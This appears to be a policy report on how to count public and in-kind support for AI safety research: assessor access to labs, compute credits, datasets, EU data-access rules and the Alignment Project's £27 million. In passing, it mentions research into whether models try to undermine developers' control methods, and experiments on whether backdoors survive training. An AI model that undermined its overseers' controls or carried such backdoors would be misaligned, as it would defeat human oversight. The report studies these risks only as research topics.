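OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, lists what they may see. The list, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Each assessor gets only what its evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to control them.

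Critics think OpenAI has delivered less than it promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

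Even very deep access may add little to public knowledge if the evaluators can't publish the evidence. In November METR released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some earlier contracts were stricter. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes one that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A label such as "employee-like" is therefore a poor guide to how much other researchers will learn.

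The money is private too. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, for its evaluation work and has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A careless count could easily include such a large sum as public support.

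The White House Accord on Super Intelligence makes the distinction harder to draw. Companies that signed it in September pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and both Anthropic and OpenAI mention the accord when they explain their programmes. But it is voluntary, and the two companies had promised to use outside evaluators before they signed. They also choose the evaluators and negotiate the terms with them directly. Long before the accord, METR had received non-public access and computing credits from AI companies under similar private arrangements. The access would become brokered if a government began to select the evaluators or negotiate what they could see.

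### Whether to count brokered access

The main reason to count model access arranged by governments is that it allows some research that funding alone can't. A university with a $10 million grant can't buy an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, while US CAISI regularly receives such models. If only money were counted, a government would get no credit for obtaining them.

It would also miss some important changes. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to a set of US organisations. UK AISI could have had the same budget and computing time as before and still have been unable to test one of the models it was set up to examine.

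UK AISI's access resumed within weeks. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of the US policy. The minister did not name every model, so it is unclear from his announcement whether UK AISI now has access to Mythos 5.1.

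The same events are a good argument against giving the access a monetary value, since an annual value assigned to UK AISI's access in August would have been out of date by the end of September. A government that has bought a supercomputer can plan on several years of computing time, but access to a company's model can end whenever the company or the government of its home country changes its mind. Narayan acknowledges in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

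Two other objections concern the size of the contribution. The government spends little on the access itself, apart from staff and equipment already in its budget. The companies also get something in return, because government scientists test their products and suggest improvements. If the access is counted as a gift from the company, a fair valuation would have to subtract the value of this testing, and neither has a price.

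These objections justify leaving unpriced access out of a dollar total, but not out of the record. A tally can include credits in the total once researchers have spent them, at face value or at the company's estimated cost, as long as it states which. For all other access, it can list the model, the depth of access, the dates and who was allowed to use it. An entry for UK AISI in autumn 2026 would show no access to Mythos 5.1 in September and tests of Gemini 4 Argon in October, with no dollar figure for either.

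## How should datasets and evaluation tools be counted?

A dataset or testing tool should count as support for safety research if someone made it for that purpose. It should count once, at the cost of making and sharing it, no matter how many teams use it. If an agency collected data for other reasons, only the money spent adapting it for safety research should count. Multiplying a market price by the number of users works fairly well for computing time, but it inflates the total for anything people can copy.

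### Why copies don't add up

A programme that gives 100 teams 1,000 GPU-hours each has to supply 100,000 hours, but a dataset provider still pays for only one dataset when 100 teams download it.

Suppose a public agency made the free dataset in the invented deception project, and 200 teams download it. If a commercial supplier charges $20,000 for a similar dataset, multiplying that price by the number of teams values the agency's dataset at $4 million. If another 200 teams download it the following month, the figure rises to $8 million, although the agency has spent almost nothing extra and many of those teams would never have paid $20,000.

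Data with restricted access is a partial exception. The National Institutes of Health, for example, offers NAIRR researchers some biomedical datasets under controlled access. Staff have to check who is applying, and researchers may have to work on a secure computer. Each new team therefore adds costs for the checks and any secure computer, not for the data itself.

### Data made for other purposes

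Most of the datasets US agencies contribute to NAIRR are unrelated to AI safety. NSF lists NASA data, education statistics and the 2022 Census of Agriculture. NOAA, the weather and ocean agency, supplies its data through an open data programme it runs anyway. The agencies would have collected nearly all of this data without NAIRR, which mainly makes it easier to find and use.

Sometimes NAIRR does little more than link to a dataset. In its *Dear Colleague Letter*, NSF asked for datasets that could help people learn AI skills and said it planned "to point to these datasets" through the NAIRR website. It later selected ten. The four that ExecutiveGov names cover shipwrecks, cells, the ocean and terrain. Another subject, the security of software supply chains, is closer to safety, but protecting ordinary software isn't AI safety research. The NAIRR Pilot also warns on its dataset submission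 form that neither NSF nor the website's operator validates the entries, so listing a dataset costs them next to nothing.

Preparing data properly is expensive. *National Data Platform Receives NSF Category I Award* (Bruch, 2026) describes a five-year, $24.5 million NSF award for a platform that will help researchers find, share and analyse data stored in different places. That is $4.9 million a year for making data usable, excluding the cost of producing it. The platform serves every field of science. If safety projects accounted for 1% of its use (an illustrative figure), their share would be $49,000 a year.

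### Data and tools made for testing AI

Some government agencies contribute tools and data designed for finding out how AI systems fail. Besides its tools against adversarial attacks, DARPA offers NAIRR researchers open-source software for checking that autonomous systems behave as intended. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers test methods and datasets for assessing the safety and effectiveness of medical AI before and after a product goes on sale. UK AISI publishes Inspect, open-source software for testing language models.

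These tools don't all count in the same sense. Inspect supports safety research in the narrow sense, because researchers can use it to test advanced models for dangerous behaviour. The FDA's methods probably count only in the broad sense, because they concern the reliability of medical products. DARPA's contribution needs splitting up, because it also includes tools for giving machines common sense, which would mainly make AI more capable.

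NSF's list gives no cost for the DARPA or FDA tools. An agency could estimate the cost from its own records of staff time and contracts. UK AISI could do the same for Inspect, though that estimate should not be added to a tally that already includes the institute's budget as cash.

IBM's safety datasets and benchmarks are a private gift with no stated price. IBM's contribution to NAIRR also includes staff help and models for chemistry, materials and geography, so even a price for the whole gift wouldn't show how much of it supports safety. If the benchmarks were already online for anyone to use, IBM's main addition would be the staff time. The gift belongs in a list of safety resources, with the amount left blank until IBM says what the work cost.

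### Company data opened by law

Governments can also require companies to share data they already hold. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, imposes this requirement on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers may use the data to study "systemic risks", which include illegal content, threats to elections, and harm to children or mental health. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe separate procedures for public and non-public data.

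- **Public data, under Article 40(12).** Researchers ask the company for data that anyone can see on its service. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only what the research needs.
- **Non-public data, under Article 40(4).** Researchers must also belong to a research institution and promise to publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides whether to request the data on their behalf, normally within 80 working days. The researchers then receive a copy or work in a secure system that the data never leaves.

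AI safety researchers have apparently gained nothing so far from the Article 40(4) procedure for data access under the EU's Digital Services Act. Applications opened on 29 October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media companies, with AI features among the main subjects. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide to the procedure in Ireland, where most of the companies have their EU base, mentions one reported rejection. Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search* (2026) reports that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference on 16 September that regulators had not approved any applications. She also said that regulators put applicants through several rounds of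 questions, and that a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each.

Public data has been hard to get too. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that the social network X accepted only 4.7% of requests. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group, access to its public data for a study of risks before Hungary's elections. The study is useful research on a social network, but it isn't AI safety research in either sense.

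Article 40 may soon matter more for safety. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot under these rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). A safety team might then ask for records of how the chatbot responds to users in a mental health crisis. It is unclear how much OpenAI would have to provide, partly because the DSA has no category for large AI services. Records of past conversations would be a poor substitute for access to the model, since researchers couldn't use them to run new experiments.

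Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, explain that the access to public data X offered researchers was equivalent to a service anyone could buy for $5,000 a month or more. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promise to make access free for eligible researchers (Samuel, 2026, *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*). At the commercial price, a year's access would appear to be worth at least $60,000 per team, or $6 million for 100 teams, but X already collects the data to run its business, so its extra cost would be mostly the work of checking applications and supplying the data.

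### How national accounts value data

Statisticians face a similar problem when they measure a country's economy, because most organisations never sell the data they produce. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for statistics such as GDP, recognises data as an asset. It values data that an organisation makes for its own use at the cost of producing it. According to the United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a draft of the edition's chapter on digitalisation, that cost includes planning what to collect, gaining access to the information, and recording it.

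The Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts* explains how to estimate the cost, for governments as well as companies. In simplified form, the calculation is:

value = m × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …)

Here *w* is the total pay of everyone in an occupation, such as database managers, and *s* is the share of their time spent producing data. The mark-up *m* covers other inputs, wear on equipment and a return on capital. The calculation includes the cost of improving the data but not the cost of analysing it. Without better information, statisticians should assume that data lasts five years.

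The previous edition, from 2008, counted only the cost of putting data into the right format for a database, not the cost of acquiring or producing it. Including that cost can greatly increase the recorded value of a dataset that was expensive to collect but cheap to organise, such as decades of weather measurements.

The SNA's method is a good model for a tally because free downloads don't multiply the value. A copy bought for long-term use can count as a separate asset, but a free copy has no purchase price. However, the SNA would value a weather archive and a safety benchmark in the same way, so a tally of safety support also needs a rule about purpose.

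### Three rules applied to two invented datasets

A tally could value a dataset at the cost of making it, at the extra cost of preparing and hosting it for researchers, or at zero. The first two roughly correspond to the full cost and marginal cost of computing time. None of the government datasets or tools described above has published costs for both making and sharing it, so the figures here are invented.

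Suppose the staff who made the deception dataset earned $1.2 million in total and spent half their time on it. With a mark-up of 1.5, the SNA method gives:

1.5 × $1.2 million × 0.5 = $900,000

Documenting the dataset and hosting it for five years cost another $60,000. The other dataset is a weather archive. An agency spent $200 million collecting it for forecasts, then $300,000 preparing and hosting a version for AI researchers in all fields.

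| Rule | Weather archive | Deception dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making | $200 million | $900,000 |
| Extra cost of preparing and hosting | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Zero | $0 | $0 |
| Rule based on purpose | $0 | $960,000 |

If a tally counted what both datasets cost to make, the weather archive would account for 99.6% of the supposed support for safety. Counting only the cost of preparation and hosting would reduce its share to 83%, which is still far too high, and would leave out most of what the agency spent on the deception dataset. Counting all datasets as zero would exclude the weather archive, but it would also exclude the deception dataset.

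The rule based on purpose, in the last row, avoids both mistakes. It counts only the cost of making and sharing datasets or tools built for safety research, and the cost of adapting existing data for a safety project. If the weather agency spent $50,000 on a version of the archive with deliberately corrupted readings, to test whether AI forecasting systems cope with bad data, the tally would include that $50,000 as safety research in the broad sense, but not the other $200 million.

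The same rule works for the real contributions, even where the amounts are missing.

| Contribution | What to count | Sense of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, NOAA and farm census data | Only the cost of adapting it for a safety project | Depends on the project |
| DARPA's robustness tools | Cost of making and sharing | Broad; narrow if for advanced AI |
| FDA's test methods for medical AI | Cost of making and sharing | Broad |
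| UK AISI's Inspect | Cost of making and sharing, unless already counted as cash | Both |
| IBM's safety benchmarks | List as a private gift, with no amount | Both, depending on the benchmark |
| Company data under Article 40 | Extra cost of access for approved safety projects | Depends on the project |

People will sometimes disagree about what a dataset was for. An agency might build a collection of medical images both to train diagnostic software and to test it for bias. The safest choice is to use the purpose stated in the original budget or contract, because a description written years later may reflect whatever subject has since become popular. If the documents list several purposes without dividing the money between them, the tally can include a range from zero to the full cost.

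Cost also doesn't show how useful a dataset is. When support is counted by cost, an expensive benchmark that nobody downloads adds more to the total than a cheap one that hundreds of teams rely on. Publishing the number of users next to the cost would show the difference, as long as the two figures aren't multiplied together.

Anyone reporting yearly figures also has to decide when to count the cost. Spreading the $900,000 over the SNA's default five years gives $180,000 a year. But a benchmark may stop being useful much sooner, once new models get nearly every question right. Spread over two years, the same cost would be $450,000 a year. Recording the whole amount in the year the agency spent it avoids having to guess how long the benchmark will last.

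## Whose contribution is it, and at what stage should it be counted?

A tally should count in-kind support when researchers use it, and should list a company's gift under the company's name even if a government agency hands it out. The agency's own contribution is what it spends on running the scheme. Few programmes publish enough information for a tally to follow these rules fully. The Alignment Project, the research fund led by UK AISI, has announced £27 million from 16 named backers, but public figures appear to exist for only three of their contributions.

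### From promise to use

Suppose a company promises a public scheme up to $1 million in model credits. The scheme's committee finds 35 suitable projects and awards each $20,000 in credits. Five teams never start. The other 30 use three quarters of their credits before the rest expire.

| Stage | Amount | Reason for the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Up to $1,000,000 | |
| Allocation | $700,000 | Too few suitable projects |
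| Use | $450,000 | Teams that never started; credits that expired |

The company's press release would show the highest figure, the scheme's list of awards the middle one and the company's billing system the lowest. If answering queries costs the company 40% of the price, and the researchers would not have bought any access themselves, the company has spent $180,000 on its $1 million promise.

Allocations can also make support look larger than it is. If the scheme took back the unused $250,000 before it expired and awarded it to new teams, the awards would add up to $950,000, although researchers could use no more than $700,000. A tally of awards should subtract whatever the scheme takes back.

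Use is the best measure of what researchers received, but it makes a team that wastes half its hours on a badly written program seem better supported than a team that ran the same experiment efficiently. It is also harder to compare with cash, because grant databases record awards, which are closer to allocations. Many schemes publish allocations but not use, and in those cases a tally can use allocations if they are labelled. Commitments are worth recording in a separate column so that readers can check whether donors kept their promises.

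### What NAIRR has published about take-up

In April 2025 Antypas reported that 80% of NAIRR's partner resources were "engaged and being utilized". This could mean that researchers were using 80% of everything the partners had promised, or that 80% of the partners' contributions had at least one user. If NSF was counting partners, 80% would be about 21 of the 26 partners at the time.

The two readings can give very different results. Suppose ten companies each offer $1 million in credits, and eight of them each have one research team that spends $50,000 of those credits. Then 80% of the contributions are in use, but researchers have spent only 4% of the credits.

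OpenMined, a privacy non-profit, promised NAIRR up to $500,000 in cloud credits. Its main project in the first year was on student retention in Wisconsin. A count of contributions in use would include OpenMined whether that project used $5,000 of the credits or the full $500,000.

Slow approval may explain part of the gap between commitments and allocations. OpenMined recalls that in its first year NAIRR rejected proposals without clear recourse, reviewed slowly, and gave partners little chance to talk to applicants before deciding. OpenMined thinks the process has improved since NAIRR introduced a faster route for small projects and another for long collaborations with a partner.

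NSF doesn't appear to have published how many allocated hours NAIRR projects leave unused, but slow projects probably lose some of their hours because of the twelve-month limit.

Counting requests gives much larger numbers. OpenMined's *One Year In*, a post about the programme's first annual meeting in February 2025, reports that researchers had asked for nearly 100 million GPU-hours. At the market price of $2.74 per H100-hour, that would be worth nearly $274 million. But a request requires almost nothing from the provider, and NAIRR could have rejected every one without changing the figure. A tally based on requests would make a scheme look more generous the more people it turned away. Applicants may also ask for more than they need if they expect the committee to cut their award.

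Even as a measure of need, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing which chips the researchers wanted. NAIRR's first computers had the capacity of about 5,000 H100s, which could deliver at most 43.8 million H100-hours a year. The requests came to more than twice that if they were all for H100s, but only about 16 million H100-hours, or 37% of a year's capacity, if they were all for chips like those in the Summit supercomputer. OpenMined first cites the figure as evidence of "massive unmet need", but later in the same post takes it to suggest that "the compute is available" and that the shortage is in data.

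### Three ways to credit a gift

When a company donates credits and an agency awards them to researchers, the public pays only for the agency's work, such as reviewing applications, running the website and helping users. The amount of public support then depends on whether the gift is counted as the company's contribution or the agency's.

NAIRR shows roughly how much this matters. Its new Operations Center will cost an average of $7 million a year, while UIDP, the association of universities and companies, put industry's gifts at $80 million a year.

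| Rule | Public support | Private support |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the agency with everything | $87 million | $0 |
| Credit the company with the gift and the agency with its running costs | $7 million | $80 million, outside the tally |
| List the gift under a separate heading | $7 million | $80 million, inside the tally but not in the public total |

Public support is more than twelve times as large if the agency is credited with all the contributions. The comparison is rough, partly because the center also coordinates publicly funded computers, so less than $7 million a year will go toward distributing companies' gifts.

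Crediting the agency with everything, including what companies give, would let a government report more support for research in a year when it had cut its own spending, provided companies gave enough. It would also invite double counting, since the company will report the same gift. There is a case for this rule, because the agency chose the projects and may have persuaded the company to give. OpenAI gives the UK institute's experience and its pool of reviewed proposals as reasons for supporting the Alignment Project.

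Dividing the credit between the company and the agency avoids both problems and gives an accurate figure for public spending. But a tally of public support would then leave out the gift, even though researchers received it through a public programme and might not have got it otherwise.

A separate heading, such as "private gifts distributed by public schemes", seems the best of the three rules because it keeps the information without treating the gift as government money. Each entry should name the donor, the agency and the stage the figure refers to. The heading doesn't show whether the company would have given the credits to the same researchers anyway, but that would be hard to find out under any rule.

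The CREATE AI Act, a bill to make NAIRR permanent, could soon make it harder to tell whose contribution is being counted. It would allow NAIRR to accept donations from companies and other federal agencies, according to OpenMined. A company's donation might then appear in NAIRR's accounts as part of its income, and a transfer from another agency might appear in both agencies' accounts.

### The Alignment Project's £27 million

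The Alignment Project is a harder case because governments, companies, charities and investors all contribute, and they offer cash, credits, expert advice and investment.

The fund's headline figure has changed from a minimum amount of backing to a maximum amount to be distributed. At the launch in July 2025, the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* gave the fund's backing as "over £15 million". By December, Narayan's (2025) written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, described a consortium that would distribute "up to £15m".

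In February 2026 the fund announced another £12 million and its first 60 grants. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* said the new total of £27 million would be "made available". The UK AI Security Institute's project website, *The Alignment Project*, has since described the whole sum as "awarded" to over 60 projects. If that is correct, the average award was about £450,000.

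How much the teams have spent is a separate matter. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, says the fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after teams report their progress. If a team can't finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. Cash awards can therefore shrink between allocation and use too, though a team can at least spend cash on something else within its agreed budget.

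The fund's plans also changed. In February the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* said applications for a second round would open in the summer. The institute later said on its website that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Anyone who had already counted a second £27 million would have included an unfunded commitment.

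#### Cash and credits

It is unclear whether the original £15 million included Amazon's cloud credits, which were worth up to £5 million. The launch announcement lists the credits as one of three kinds of support, alongside grants and venture capital, without adding them up. CIFAR's announcement of the fund, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025), describes the £15 million first and then says the fund would provide the credits "in addition". The institute told applicants that it had £15 million to distribute to research proposals, and that its "substantial compute budget" was with Amazon and other providers.

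If Amazon's credits are on top of the £27 million, the Alignment Project is worth up to £32 million. If the £27 million already includes them, at most £22 million of it is cash.

Other companies may have given credits as well. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists both Anthropic and Amazon as sources of computing, and the project's website now mentions credits for querying AI models. Microsoft's contribution could be cash, credits or both. The amount of cash might therefore be less than £22 million.

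Venture capital should not count as a gift, because the investor gets a share of the company in return. Schmidt Sciences, one of the charities behind the fund, wrote that the project would "seek" such investment, which suggests that at least some of it was not yet in place.

#### Public and private money

The UK AI Security Institute lists the backers but not how much each gave. The table adds the amounts that some backers have published.

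| Backer | Published amount | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) | Company |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in credits | Company |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Up to C$1 million (about £0.5 million) | Mostly public |
| UK AISI, UKRI, ARIA (a UK research funding agency), Australia's AI Safety Institute | Not stated | Public |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | Not stated | Companies |
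| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures | Not stated | Charities and investors |

The Canadian conversion assumes C$1.85 to the pound. If the £27 million includes all three published amounts in full, the source of about £16 million is unknown, or about £21 million if the total leaves out Amazon's credits. The British government's share must be less than this unexplained amount, since several other backers also contributed, but the public record doesn't show whether it is nearer £2 million or £20 million.

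OpenAI's contribution is the easiest to trace. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes it as a grant that Renaissance Philanthropy is helping to administer, and says the grant did not influence the selection process. The money funds more of the proposals that UK AISI had already reviewed. At the average of £450,000 per project, the £5.6 million grant would support about 12 projects. A tally could credit OpenAI with all 12 or with 21% of every project. The total is £5.6 million either way, but the choice would matter to anyone who wanted to know which projects the government had paid for.

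UK AISI also contributes its researchers' time. They spent about four weeks helping each of the 101 shortlisted teams improve its proposal, and they advise the successful teams during their projects. Assuming each shortlisted team took up one day of a researcher's time per week, the first stage alone used about 400 working days, or nearly two years of one person's work. This is public support, but the institute's budget already pays for it.

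#### How three backers can claim the same pound

Canada's four projects show how double counting can happen. Brooks includes them among the 16 projects in the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR, and they also belong to the Alignment Project, the fund that UK AISI leads. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, announced two of the four grants because the recipients are its fellows, and its announcement mentions both programmes. A reader who collected all three accounts could easily record six or more projects instead of four.

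Suppose one of these teams receives its C$165,000, about £89,000, and another £20,000 in Amazon credits. (The credits are invented.) Each backer could describe its part in the project accurately and report the following amounts:

| Who reports the support | Amount |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, as leader of the fund | £109,000 |
| CIFAR, as the Canadian funder | £109,000 |
| Amazon, as donor of the credits | £20,000 |
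| **Total reported** | **£238,000** |
| **Total the team received** | **£109,000** |

Each pound of credits appears three times. To count it once, a tally should start from what the team received and trace each item back to whoever paid for it. Here that means £89,000 from CIFAR and £20,000 from Amazon. UK AISI would get credit for its staff time and for organising the fund, but not for the £109,000.

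Grant databases and news reports can also make it unclear who funded what. The British government's grant finder lists *The Alignment Project* as a single "£15 million global fund". The entry names several backers but doesn't give their shares, so anyone who copied the figure into a table of British government grants would credit the UK with money from Canada and from American charities. UKTN's headline *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK’s AI Security Institute* (2026) could lead a reader to add OpenAI's money to the institute's own budget, although that money supports researchers elsewhere.

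The UK AI Security Institute could probably settle most of this from existing documents. According to its *How to apply*, other funders in the group may issue their own agreements with successful applicants. Each agreement should show who is paying. If the institute published its list of projects with the funder, cash and credits for each, readers could work out the public share.

### Other ways to count support twice

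The table gives four examples of similar mistakes that can happen within one government's accounts. The $50,000 of cloud time and the £8 million from UK AISI's budget are invented figures.

| Mistake | Sum | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the £225 million spent on Isambard-AI to five years of its hours at £1.11 each | £450 million | £225 million |
| Adding a $300,000 grant to the $50,000 of cloud time it paid for | $350,000 | $300,000 |
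| Adding UK AISI's £66 million budget to the whole Alignment Project, if £8 million of the fund came from that budget | £93 million | £85 million |
| Adding NAIRR's 266 agency-supported projects to its 172 industry-supported ones | 438 projects | No more than 350 |

A tally of public support for safety research should count hours of supercomputer time and leave out the purchase of the machine. Only the hours can be assigned to particular projects, and their full cost already includes a share of the purchase price.

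The cloud example is a realistic risk for the Alignment Project, because its grants can pay for access to computing. If the cloud provider also listed that time as support for safety research, the same money would be counted twice, as cash and as computing. The fund requires applicants to declare any other funding for their project, which should help catch some of these cases. If the team paid for the computing time, that time should be counted under the grant.

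The NAIRR figures imply that at least 88 projects had resources from both an agency and a company. The number could be higher if some of the 350 projects used neither. A tally can still convert the public and company hours to hours on the same type of chip and add them together, because this doesn't count any hour twice.

Project numbers would make duplicates easier to find. NAIRR already assigns them. OpenMined's collaboration with Indiana University, for example, is NAIRR250484. If agencies and companies attached its project number to every award, a reader could match their lists without guessing from titles and researchers' names.

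### Projects that are only partly about safety

Some projects combine safety research with other work. For these, a tally should multiply the hours by the share that went to safety, and publish the share:

safety hours = total hours × safety share

If a team uses 30,000 of its 100,000 GPU-hours to test whether backdoors survive further training and the rest to make its model faster, only the 30,000 hours count as safety research. At $2.74 an hour, they are worth $82,200. Counting the whole project as safety research would raise that figure to $274,000.

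The best evidence for the share is a record of which experiments used the hours. Without one, someone has to estimate the share from the project description, which can be difficult. For example, under a grant from the Alignment Project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a new optimiser, a procedure that adjusts a model's internal values during training. They want to make the results of training easier to predict, so that developers can steer models towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. The fund supports the whole project as alignment research, but a stricter reader might count only the work on prediction and steering.

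Researchers at Indiana University are building a tool that removes patients' identities from medical records. Their project isn't safety research in the narrow sense, but if the definition includes privacy research, either the whole project could count or only the part that develops new methods.

When the share is uncertain, a range is more honest than a single percentage. The hours and shares below are invented.

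| Project | GPU-hours | Safety share, narrow | Safety share, broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in language models | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |
| More predictable training | 40,000 | 25% to 100% | 25% to 100% |
| Removing identities from medical records | 20,000 | 0% | 50% to 100% |
| **Safety hours** | | **110,000 to 140,000** | **120,000 to 160,000** |

Preparatory work should count if the team needs it only for the safety experiment. In Geodesic Research's study of stories about dangerous AI, the hours spent training models from scratch were part of the experiment, so the whole project counts. If the team had trained a model for a commercial product and then tested it for deception, only the testing would count.

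Other work can't be divided even in principle. The same experiment on how a model reaches its answers may help one researcher detect deception and another improve the model's performance. Splitting the hours equally would look precise but have no better basis than any other split. As with datasets, the purpose stated at the outset is a more defensible guide. If the application gives both purposes equal weight, the contribution can be reported as a range from zero to all of the hours.

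Whoever estimates the share should say how they did it. A reviewer who reads the description without knowing which scheme it came from would have less reason than the applicants to exaggerate or play down its safety content.

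## Should in-kind support be added to cash spending or reported separately?

A tally should report in-kind support next to the cash total, in physical units such as GPU-hours, and should not add the two by default. A combined total depends heavily on the price chosen for computing time, and it doesn't show how much researchers can spend on salaries. It is still useful in some cases, such as when a government wants to know the full cost of its support. Research statistics and foreign aid have the most developed rules on this question.

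### Four possible totals

The table applies four methods to the invented project's $300,000 grant and 100,000 GPU-hours.

| Method | Reported support | Who uses something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Cash only | $300,000 | Grant databases |
| Cash plus computing at the government's cost | $450,000 to $525,000 | Studies of public facilities, such as the one on XSEDE |
| Cash plus computing at market value | $574,000 | US cost-sharing rules; foreign aid statistics |
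| Separate figures | $300,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours | NAIRR and AIRR, in their awards |

The best argument for counting only cash is that anyone can check the figure against a payment. Cash can also buy whatever a project needs most. But a cash-only total depends on whether a government gives support as money or in kind. Suppose the UK began charging teams £1.11 per GPU-hour for Isambard-AI and gave them grants to cover the bill. The cash total for a project like the invented one would rise by £111,000, although the team would run the same experiments on the same machine.

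Adding in-kind support at the government's cost solves this problem, because the total is then the amount the public paid. The method's main weakness is that it can hide a cut in cash funding. If a government took £5 million out of safety grants and instead gave projects computing time that cost £5 million, the total would stay the same, but some teams would have to lay off staff. Arranging access to an unreleased model also adds almost nothing to the total, however useful the access is.

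Market value is better than cost for comparing countries. Suppose one country gives a team $274,000 to rent 100,000 GPU-hours, and another spends $150,000 to provide the same hours on a public machine. Both teams can do the same research, and at market value both countries get the same credit. However, the second country never spent $274,000, and its total would rise and fall with rental prices.

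Reporting in-kind support separately, in physical units, avoids having to choose a price. But it gives no total, because GPU-hours, a dataset and permission to test a model have no common unit. Readers who need a single number will convert the units themselves, perhaps using the wrong price or assuming the wrong chip.

The University of Chicago reduces that risk by publishing the hours and an estimated value together. Its website shows a dollar figure only if the source and date of the rental rates are on record. The university also explains there that its average rate has risen because its cluster consisted mostly of A40 chips in 2023 and mostly of the much newer H200s in 2026. Someone who saw only the dollar figures could mistake an increase due to better chips for an increase in computing time.

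### How official research statistics treat free resources

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which the Isambard-AI grant uses to define research, measures the amount of research that organisations carry out. This is not quite the same as the amount of support they receive. The manual has different rules for different kinds of free or shared resources.

| Resource | Rule | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
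| Buildings that a research institution uses free of charge | The user may include an estimated cost or market value | 4.33 to 4.35 |
| Special research facilities that a government owns | Users include any charges they pay; the owner may include upkeep that the charges don't cover | 4.36 to 4.37 |
| Purchase of a machine | Include the full price when the spending takes place, and no depreciation afterwards | 4.38 and 4.44 to 4.46 |
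| A computer used for research and other work | Divide the cost, for example by staff numbers or time | 4.56 |
| Laboratory equipment or materials received free | Exclude from research totals; the market value may appear separately | 4.112 |

None of these rules exactly covers free computing time. It is more like free use of a building or facility, whose cost can be included in the total, than a gift of equipment, whose value is excluded. The value of a server that a company gave to a university would probably be left out, but an estimate for free time on an identical server at a government centre could be included. The manual warns statisticians not to count the same cost for both the supplier and the user.

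The manual's rule on machines affects when support is recorded. If 5% of Isambard-AI's hours go to safety research and the whole £225 million is treated as the purchase price, the full-cost method used for the invented project gives £2.25 million a year for five years. The manual's approach would record the entire £11.25 million when the government bought the machine, and only running costs after that. This stretches the rule a little, since the manual divides costs between research and other activities, not between fields of research. The five-year totals are the same, but under the manual's approach support for safety would appear to fall sharply just as researchers started using the machine.

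The manual's treatment of tax relief is a better model for AI safety. Some governments encourage research by reducing the taxes of companies that do it. The manual describes this as public financial support but excludes it from the figures for government funding and recommends measuring it separately (paragraphs 4.100 to 4.103). It also measures research staff both in full-time equivalents and in money. Official statistics therefore already report some kinds of support alongside the main total.

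Paragraph 4.80 strongly recommends collecting figures from the organisations that do the research, because they know how much they spent, when, and on what. For computing time, the accounts of research teams and computer centres are therefore a better source than a ministry's announcements.

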